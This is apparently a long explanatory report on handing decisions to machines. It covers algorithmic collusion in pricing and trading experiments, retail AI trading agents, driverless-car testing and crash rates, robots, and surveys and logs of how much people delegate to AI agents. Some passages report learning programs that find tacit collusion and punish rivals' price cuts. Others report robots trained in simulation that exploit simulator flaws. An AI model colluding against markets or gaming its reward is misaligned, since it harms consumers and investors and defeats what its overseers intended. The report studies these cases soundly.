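The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over competition. If each firm would earn 10 under competition and 20 in a perfect cartel, each program earned 17 to 19. To find out why, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned responses that made a price cut unprofitable.

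In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found something similar in a simulated financial market. Their programs had private information about an asset's value and traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. A program that trades heavily on such information reveals it through the price and leaves less profit for the others. When there was little random trading, the programs learned to hold back and to punish heavy trading when the price revealed it. When there was a lot, a program that traded heavily and did badly by chance lowered its estimate of that strategy and rarely tried it again, so all the programs ended up trading too cautiously. In both cases they made extra profits, and prices reflected less of their private information.

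FMSB argues that collusion between AI agents is in principle no different from collusion between two human traders. The economic harm may well be the same, but the evidence differs because human conspirators often leave messages that an investigator can read, whereas the programs in Dou and colleagues' market had no agreement to record. Removing the punishment strategy would not solve the problem in their second case, because the programs there were not using one.

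Both experiments used a few simple learners in an unchanging environment, and Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Real markets have more participants and change much faster. Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from petrol stations rather than financial markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. One would expect that pattern from learned collusion, but the economists had to infer who used the software from changes in pricing behaviour and could not observe what it had learned.

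### Trading agents for the public

In 2026 several US brokers began letting AI agents trade on behalf of ordinary customers. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the first launch, by the broker Public, to 31 March. Robinhood followed on 27 May, the crypto exchange Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June.

Robinhood lets customers connect an agent from another company and describe what they want, such as buying shares that have fallen sharply and selling them when they recover. The agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts into it. Robinhood sends a notification after each trade and provides a button that disconnects the agent (Robinhood, 2026). The service started with shares, and Finder reports that options soon followed. A product manager told Fortune (2026) that the first version was mainly for technically skilled customers, from whom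 the company wanted to learn.

The separate account limits losses in a way anyone can understand. If the agent only buys shares with the customer's own money, the customer can't lose more than the deposit. The limit would be less reliable if agents could borrow or sell certain options, because those losses can exceed the money in the account. A disconnect button helps only if someone is watching. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may be hard to stop in real time.

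According to the same disclosures, Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and customers bear all the risk of the agents' orders. At a professional firm, the staff who set the limits are separate from the model and usually know how it works. A retail customer may have a full-time job and no training, and may be the only person supervising the agent.

Customers' goals are also harder to state than a professional trading desk's. In a letter to the SEC, members of Congress Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues point out that an agent may not know how much risk an investor can bear or when she will need the money. An agent told to make a profit could put a house deposit into one volatile share and still be following its instructions. They ask 13 questions, including whether an outside agent changes a broker's duties to its customer, what liability the AI's developer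 has, and whether the SEC requires limits on funding and order size. They also ask whether agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades at once.

The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, warns more generally that an agency too quick to treat novelty as suspect can stifle innovation.

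Professional traders are more hesitant about using such agents. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to stay in work for a while because agents might go rogue and because relationships matter in their business. A bond trader may learn from a phone call that a fund needs to sell, which no price feed would show. *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility* (Barnes, 2026) describes a panel where traders at large investment firms said that duties to clients must limit how far they automate. A firm that loses a client's savings has to give a better explanation than that an agent made the decision.

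Traders have an interest in saying that nobody can replace them, and some of their managers are less sure. Risk.net's *AI could shrink trader roles* describes senior staff considering whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. In Ang's *Who's trading your crypto?* (2026), the head of a crypto data company says that trading through agents will be normal by 2028, although his business may gain if it is. The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress* quotes an Invesco trading head who thinks automation has already gone too far and left desks short of junior staff. If he is right, Catalini and colleagues' concern about firms training too few people who can later check AI's work applies to trading too.

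The difference between professional traders and retail customers probably has more to do with who bears the loss than with what the agents can do. Robinhood's customers risk their own deposits, and its terms make them responsible for the losses. A professional trader is responsible for other people's money, often in far larger amounts.

### When losses spread

Firms can let software choose each order because its goal is measurable, and they find out quickly whether it is making money. That does not make the software safe for everyone else, because a firm's profit leaves out most of the harm to other people. For example, a strategy might earn a firm $10 million a year but have a 1% annual chance of a failure that would cost the firm $400 million. The firm's expected loss is $4 million a year, so it gains $6 million on average and runs the strategy. If the same failure would also do $1 billion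 of net harm to others, the expected harm to them is $10 million a year. This exceeds the firm's gain, so the strategy does more harm than good overall.

A loss limit might cut the firm's own loss to $40 million and raise its average gain to $9.6 million. Unless the limit also reduces the harm to others, the strategy still costs everyone combined $0.4 million a year. The limit usually does reduce that harm, because a system that stops early moves prices less. But the firm chose the limit to protect itself and has no particular reason to set it where other people would want it.

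Limits that protect individual firms can make a price fall worse when many firms act on them at once. If ten firms each set their systems to sell after a 3% fall, a 3% fall sets off ten sales, which may push the price down far enough to trigger another firm's limit. The firms whose systems paused during the Flash Crash were being prudent, but their absence from the market is a large part of why some shares traded at a penny.

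The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that trading algorithms have improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some kinds may make periods of stress worse. Learning systems that use the same data could add to this risk. The AFM cites a false post on X in April 2025, which claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. The S&P 500 went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up within minutes, then fell back after the White House denied the story. The AFM blames trading models that reacted in the same way at the same time, but people read the post too, and the size of the swing alone doesn't show how much of it came from their trades and how much from the software's.

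The AFM wants firms to test whether their models would react in the same way as other firms' models under stress. This is difficult for a firm to do alone because it does not know how its competitors' systems will react. An exchange can see every firm's orders and halt all their trading at once, as the futures exchange did in 2010. However, it sees only its own market, and many shares trade on several.

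## Driverless vehicles and robots, from test sites to public places

Companies that build driverless vehicles release them in stages and restrict where each version may drive, because a collision cannot be undone, unlike the worst trades of the Flash Crash, which exchanges could cancel.

### Automation levels and operating limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels:

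| Level | What the system does | What a person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive | Ordinary car |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and take over at any moment | Ford's BlueCruise |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | Stay in the driver's seat and take over on request | Very few cars |
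| 4 | Drives in set conditions and needs no supervision | Nothing, within those conditions | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing | None yet |

Like the levels for AI agents, these levels do not rank systems by skill. For example, a shuttle that runs without a driver around a campus at walking pace is Level 4.

Engineers call the conditions in which a system may drive, such as the roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off interstates and freeways between 2021 and 2024. Limits like this confine the cars to a bounded part of an open street network.

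Kobe in Japan opened a driverless urban rail line in 1981, 39 years before Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Railways are a more bounded setting than roads, partly because trains cannot steer. Signals divide the line into sections and keep each train out of any section that another occupies, so the control system mainly has to track the train's position and speed and check whether the next section is free. Fences and platform doors keep people off the line. A driverless car has to predict what cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers will do, and most of them can move into its path.

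Agrawal and colleagues think the hard part of driving is recognising which situation the car is in, since people can say fairly easily what it should do in each one.

### From simulation to an empty driver's seat

Testing starts in simulation, where a crash hurts no one. Engineers can replay a recorded drive and change it, for instance by making a cyclist swerve. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated tests of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The system crashed about once every 240 miles, compared with once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. The simulator gave it the correct positions of nearby objects, so faulty sensors could not have caused the crashes. But the accuracy of such an estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. If the simulated drivers never brake for a car that cuts in, the tests will include crashes that real drivers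 would avoid.

On a closed track, engineers check whether the real brakes and sensors behave as they did in simulation. They can push a dummy out from behind a parked van to see whether the car stops, but they can only test situations they have thought of. In tests on public roads, the car also encounters situations nobody thought of, and a trained safety driver sits at the wheel.

When the safety driver takes over, no crash happens, so engineers simulate what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained drivers and includes simulated collisions in its results. That was enough driving to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions, but far too little to detect them in serious ones. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with a serious injury or death at 0.21 per million miles in its areas. At that rate, human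 drivers would have had about 1.3 such crashes over the same distance.

If cars crash at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of no crash in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate of such crashes was lower than that of human drivers. For fatal crashes, the figures for human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study imply about 136 million miles.

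Crash records from supervised testing reflect the car and its safety driver together. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, but this does not show how often the cars would have crashed without supervision. Measuring that rate requires removing the safety driver first.

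Waymo therefore bases the decision on its own safety case, a formal argument, backed by test results, that a particular version of the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses crash statistics afterwards to check whether the argument was sound. Regulators can add further stages. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment.

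### Why people make poor monitors

A company could avoid this problem by keeping a person at the wheel indefinitely, but people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The backup driver had been watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

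That looks like a lapse by one person, and Athey and colleagues' model would explain it as someone making less effort when working with a capable machine. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) suggests that effort is only part of the problem. On a test track, volunteers supervised a car that drove itself reliably for about half an hour. The vehicle in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road, which the volunteers had to avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but they apparently expected the car to respond, despite having received instructions about the system's limits.

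The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Teoh and colleagues did their study, is a research group funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives similar reasons for concern about the Level 2 systems already on sale: supervising them is monotonous and tires drivers' attention, and many drivers trust the technology too much. A Level 4 car doesn't need a human to supervise it, but it has to handle every failure itself, at least until it has stopped somewhere safe.

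### Where driverless taxis run

By September 2026, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo does not publish fleet sizes by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Der letzte Führerscheinneuling, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and only dozens in Denver. In California, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

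The area where these cars may drive is growing quickly. Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) on 14 October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a car. Later that month, the company began adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

Its main US rivals are Amazon's Zoox and Tesla. Both are expanding, although *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some passengers of the three companies have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several large cities. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a figure now over a year old.

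### How the crash rates compare

US companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo is the only US operator that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate, so its record cannot be assumed to hold for Tesla or Zoox.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas without a human driver. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same distance there would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, while its cars had 3. The size of the reduction is uncertain because there were so few crashes, but if the human estimate is right, the 95% confidence interval is about 85% to 99%.

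Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury show where the difference comes from:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, had already found the 96% reduction in crashes at junctions after 56.7 million miles (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Rear-end crashes have fallen least, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

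These are the company's own calculations, and a fair human crash rate to compare them with is hard to establish. Operators have had to report scrapes that most drivers would never report. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found one crash per 42,017 miles for test cars between 2014 and 2017, against one per about 500,000 miles for conventional cars, but many of the test cars' crashes were low-speed bumps.

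Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the reports of 736 crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with a known non-fatal injury, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but drivers with the average human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, so this is weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower.

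The two sets of results agree on the direction but differ greatly on how often human drivers have injury crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo expects 6.71 injury crashes per million miles from human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is reasonable given where its cars drive, but the adjustments account for much of its 90% reduction in that city. A harsher test is to compare Waymo's injury crash rate there, 0.67, with the unadjusted 1.27. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower, although the periods and definitions do not match exactly.

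Driverless car crashes cause fewer injuries partly because the cars are often empty. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes across all US operators and found that 28% of the more serious driverless ones involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, and those trips create some risk if they add traffic.

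Jang also tested how far researchers can rely on the companies' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had run into the other vehicle. A language model that read only the operators' descriptions identified 7 of them. Teoh and colleagues had used such descriptions to conclude that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. Jang's analysis of the contact data still supports that conclusion, because automated cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle from behind, while the two numbers are equal among human drivers.

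The average human driver is also a limited benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful driver does better. The benchmark covers surface streets in places with little snow, whereas Waymo now also operates in Denver, where snow is common. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the areas studied is still strong, because several methods with different weaknesses give the same result.

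### Help from a distance

All of those miles included help from people elsewhere. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of the agents are in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to The Verge's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*.

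A Waymo car that meets a line of cones might send a query to a remote human agent about whether the lane is closed. The agent looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route, while the car continues to use its own sensors and control its own steering and brakes. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that agents give advice only when the driving system requests it, and that the car can reject their suggestions. In rare cases, some US staff may prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo told Congress in February that this had never happened outside training.

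Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. techyes (2026) reports that they occasionally drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph, when it has stopped in a bad position and would otherwise have to wait for someone to arrive.

Companies mostly keep secret how often their staff step in. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, put 14 questions to seven companies, and Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised their refusal to disclose this figure. Staffing levels give only a very loose upper limit. Waymo's fleet was driving about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each agent answered one request a minute without a break, 70 agents could handle 4,200 an hour, or one every six miles. The true rate could be a hundred times lower.

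Philip Koopman, an engineer and longstanding critic of the industry, says that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that the useful question is whether the car and its remote helpers are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record is largely enough to answer that for the fleet as it has operated so far, because it reflects the helpers' work as well as the car's, but it does not show what happens when the helpers are too busy.

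On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from a human agent. Seventy agents can serve thousands of cars only if the requests are spread out, and so many came at once that answers were late. Cars blocked junctions until the company suspended its service.

A stationary car is usually considered safe, but it can block an ambulance, and crash rates do not count such obstructions. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews.

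### The Cruise collision

Pulling over can do more harm than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the event as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath, and Teoh and colleagues think this probably injured her further.

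The car pulled over, which is sensible after most minor collisions, because its software failed to recognise that it was in a different situation. The programmers did not need better judgement, because everyone would have agreed that the car should not drag an injured person. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' view of driving, but the car had no safe default like the one in their model, because neither stopping nor pulling over is always safe. A human driver who had just felt the impact would very probably have got out to look.

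California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the second movement. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. Its chief executive resigned that November. A year later the company admitted filing a false report with federal investigators, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

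The collision ended Cruise's driverless service, even though a human driver caused the first impact and a table of crash rates would count it as only one event. This was partly because of how the company treated regulators, but people also find it hard to forgive a machine for a mistake that almost no person would make. Lower average crash rates may not protect other companies from the same reaction.

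### Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Robots that handle objects have also moved from places built for machines towards places built for people. Agrawal and colleagues write that early rule-based AI could guide factory robots in highly controlled settings but could not handle the complexity of most other settings.

A welding robot in a car factory typically works inside a fence, and each part arrives in the same position. Because opening the gate stops the robot, it can be fast and strong without having to recognise people. Warehouses are slightly more open. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025. It has long kept many of its shelf-carrying machines in areas closed to most staff, where they navigate by floor markers. In 2022 it introduced Proteus, a model that can move among workers.

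Much of the paid work done by humanoid robots has been in narrow settings, though they look suited to more open ones. In 2025 the start-up Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over 11 months. The robots repeatedly took parts from a rack and placed them in a welding fixture. A human shape lets a robot use equipment designed for people, but does not enable it to decide what to do in an unfamiliar room.

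Homes are much harder, since no two kitchens are alike and nobody has written down where everything goes. The company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for a $20,000 household humanoid, with deliveries planned for 2026. For chores the robot has not learned, the owner can book a session in which an employee sees through its cameras and guides it remotely. Unlike Waymo's remote staff, who answer questions, this employee performs the task. The company also gains recordings for training the robot, but the owner has to let a stranger look round the house.

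### Why skills learned in simulation can fail

Developers would prefer to train such robots in simulation, where a robot can practise millions of times without breaking anything, much as game programs learn through self-play. However, a simulated kitchen only approximates a real one, whereas a chess program practises under the same rules that apply on the board.

Friction shows how a small error can matter. Suppose a robot lifts a jar weighing 10 newtons (about a kilogram) between two fingers. The grip holds if

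2 × friction coefficient × force from each finger ≥ 10.

If the simulated coefficient is 0.5, each finger has to press with 10 newtons, and the robot may learn to use 12 to be safe. If the real jar is wet and the coefficient is 0.25, each finger needs 20 newtons, so the robot drops the jar. Developers can instead train the robot on many friction values, which is called domain randomisation. If the robot cannot sense how slippery an object is and has to allow for a coefficient of 0.2, it will learn to press with at least 25 newtons, which may crush something soft.

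Training can also reward a robot for exploiting a mistake in the simulator. If the software lets a hand pass slightly through an object, the robot may come to depend on that, just as OpenAI's boat came to depend on targets that kept reappearing.

In 2019 OpenAI used domain randomisation to train a robotic hand, entirely in simulation, to turn a Rubik's Cube. The real hand succeeded about 60% of the time on moderately scrambled cubes and 20% on the hardest. Those results are old, but they illustrate how hard it is to simulate contact, which helps to explain why driverless taxis reached the public before general household robots. A car mainly has to avoid touching things, so its simulator can model contact crudely, but a household robot needs a more accurate simulator because it has to touch things all day.

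### Better machines or simpler surroundings

A company that wants a machine to run alone in more places can improve the machine or change the places. Railways, fenced factory cells and floor markers all rely heavily on changed surroundings, so they worked with fairly simple control systems. The company has to pay for these changes again at every new site, so they suit a warehouse that handles a million parcels better than a flat where a robot would wash the dishes.

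Driverless taxi companies cannot close a city's streets to other traffic, so they choose streets their cars can handle, map them in advance, and add more as the system improves. Waymo was able to expand in October partly because it could take much the same car and software to new districts, whereas a railway would have had to lay track.

Regulations are also part of a driverless vehicle's surroundings. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that US regulators cleared some robotaxis without steering wheels in July and may eventually let them omit the brake pedal. This removes a requirement written for human drivers, but it also prevents a police officer from getting into a stalled car and driving it out of the way.

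A warehouse owner who closes an aisle to people affects only her own staff. If a city redesigned its junctions or restricted crossing places to suit driverless cars, it would also be deciding for pedestrians and cyclists. The crash rate might then fall partly because some of them had stopped going out.

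## What people and firms hand over to AI agents

AI agents that work on a computer deal only with files, messages and accounts, but much of their work is as open-ended as that of a household robot, which has to cope with whatever is in the kitchen. Someone who asks an agent to organise a conference or tidy up a company's records rarely states everything that matters. The logs kept by the companies that develop these agents are the largest record of how much people let agents do on their own.

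### How long agents run alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. The most detailed data come from Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default, users must approve each of its actions. The researchers timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, it asked a question or the user stopped it.

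Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth, but if more capable models had caused it, turn length should have jumped on the day each model was released. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

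New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely moved from approving each step to supervising. Some of this difference may arise because people who disliked the agent's work stopped using it before their 750th session.

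When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. When users interrupted it, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. These figures fit two of the usual explanations for keeping people involved: they know what they want, and they have information about the case that the machine lacks. However, Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories.

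The product people use also affects how much they delegate. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated the AI's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored higher than the company's chat and office products for 26 of 31 types of output. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The gap in autonomy scores was still 0.26 points when the same class of model did the work in both. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

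Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more than people who chat with it. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of that business use as automation, compared with about 50% on its chat site. The business share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified, so it probably does not mean that firms began delegating less.

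### What the logs leave out

A user who switches off approvals may have good reason to trust the agent, or may just be tired of clicking. If a task takes 200 actions and checking each one takes ten seconds, approving them all takes about 33 minutes. Suppose one unchecked task in 1,000 ends in an accident that the checks would have prevented. If the accident takes 100 hours to repair, skipping the checks adds an average of 6 minutes per task, and the user is right to skip them. If it takes 1,000 hours, the average is an hour and the user is wrong to skip them, but the logs would look the same in both cases until the accident happened.

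They would also look the same if someone else had to make the repairs. Users choose their settings based on how much a mistake would hurt them, much as trading firms choose their loss limits.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls, single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A low rate per action can still mean a high rate per task. If an agent took 200 actions and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be about 80%. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, and many are as ordinary as an email to a customer.

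People were less involved in the harder work. They were involved in some way in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic says this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and the company itself is an extreme example. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August its agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) highlights the estimate that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week.

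Even so, the agents spent more time waiting for people than working. One engineer complained that the agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents and by having some agents review or sort other agents' requests.

The results of agents' work are better evidence of whether delegating to them is wise than the permissions people give them. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents at the same rate as code written by people. This is encouraging, but the comparison includes only faults that somebody noticed, and Anthropic's staff know these models unusually well.

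### What people say they want

Surveys can cover tasks that nobody has handed over yet. In the first half of 2025, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers to rate how much they would want an AI to do tasks from their own jobs if it could do the whole task. On average they favoured automating 46% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford survey of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. The workers may have been protecting their jobs, or they may have known about difficulties that the experts had overlooked. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

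Wheeler and colleagues extended the question to life outside work. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person saw nine tasks drawn at random from a pool of 45, with five tasks for each of nine areas of life, and rated "how much of the task would you want it to do?" from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). As in the Stanford survey, respondents were to assume that the AI could do the task completely.

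People most wanted to delegate tasks in travel (average 2.40) and communication (2.37). Professional work averaged 1.96, about the same as physical health and creative work, and mental health came last at 1.51. People were divided on personal finance, where 17% of answers favoured delegating the whole task and 19% favoured delegating none of it. Across all areas, only 15% of answers favoured complete delegation.

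Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. A one-point rise in trust, on a five-point scale, went with a rise of about 0.47 in the amount they wanted to delegate. Trust averaged 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health. If the same relationship held between areas of life, this difference in trust would explain about 0.39 of the 0.89-point gap in how much people wanted to delegate in those two areas, or less than half. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it. Concern about privacy was highest for mental health and finance, but it made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

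The question told respondents to assume the machine was capable, so these answers suggest that doubts about its ability aren't the only reason people hold back. But respondents may not have managed to set those doubts aside, which would explain why trust mattered so much.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would like the AI to do the task, and conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly kept a right of review, approval or final decision, while 25.6% asked for both help and independent action. Respondents who did not mention a final say may have taken it for granted or not cared about it, so the evidence that people widely want to approve decisions is weaker than the conclusion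 suggests. The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts, with 62% holding a positive view of AI.

Work experience seems to make people more doubtful about how much AI can do. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. People who had worked for at least 15 years put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation. Probably some of them are right about this and some are overestimating themselves.

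### What firms allow

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller firms the share stayed at 22%.

KPMG questioned 204 leaders of large American organisations for its *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026). The most popular way to limit the risks of agents, chosen by 52%, was to have a person validate the output without overseeing each step. A third said people in their organisation overrode AI case by case, with no formal criteria.

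Some firms also rule out autonomous decisions for certain high-risk uses. KPMG's page for the third quarter puts the share at 49%, while reports in October 2026 put it at 67%, up from 22%. That rise does not appear on KPMG's page, and the 67% in its previous survey was the share of leaders who said their chief executive actively owned AI as a priority. The larger increase may have come from one of KPMG's separate surveys of three industries, each of which covers 100 leaders. An earlier global survey, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, found 43%, but it sampled different firms, so the 49% is not clear evidence of an increase.

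About half of large American firms say they have a list of forbidden uses. The survey did not test whether firms enforce these lists. Firms without a list may have little to forbid, for example if they use agents only to summarise meetings.

### Why software came first

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. This is partly because programmers built these agents and tried them first. Counting tool calls also inflates programming's share, because an agent that edits a file 50 times makes 50 calls. But programmers had also spent decades making their own mistakes easy to fix, and agents benefit from the same practices.

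A developer typically gives the agent a branch, a separate copy of the code where it can work without affecting anyone else. The agent makes a change and runs the tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. A version-control system such as Git records every saved change, so the developer can compare the new code with the old before merging it into the main copy. If a fault appears a month later, the developer can restore the earlier version with a command or two.

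This gives programming quick feedback, reversible mistakes and as many attempts as the agent needs, as in a closed setting. Most office work has no equivalent of the tests. A program can check that a spreadsheet adds up, but not that a letter will calm an angry client. Drafting the letter is still as reversible as writing code, because nothing happens until someone sends it. A firm could therefore let an agent draft freely and leave the last step to a person, which is roughly what the respondent with the appointments wanted.

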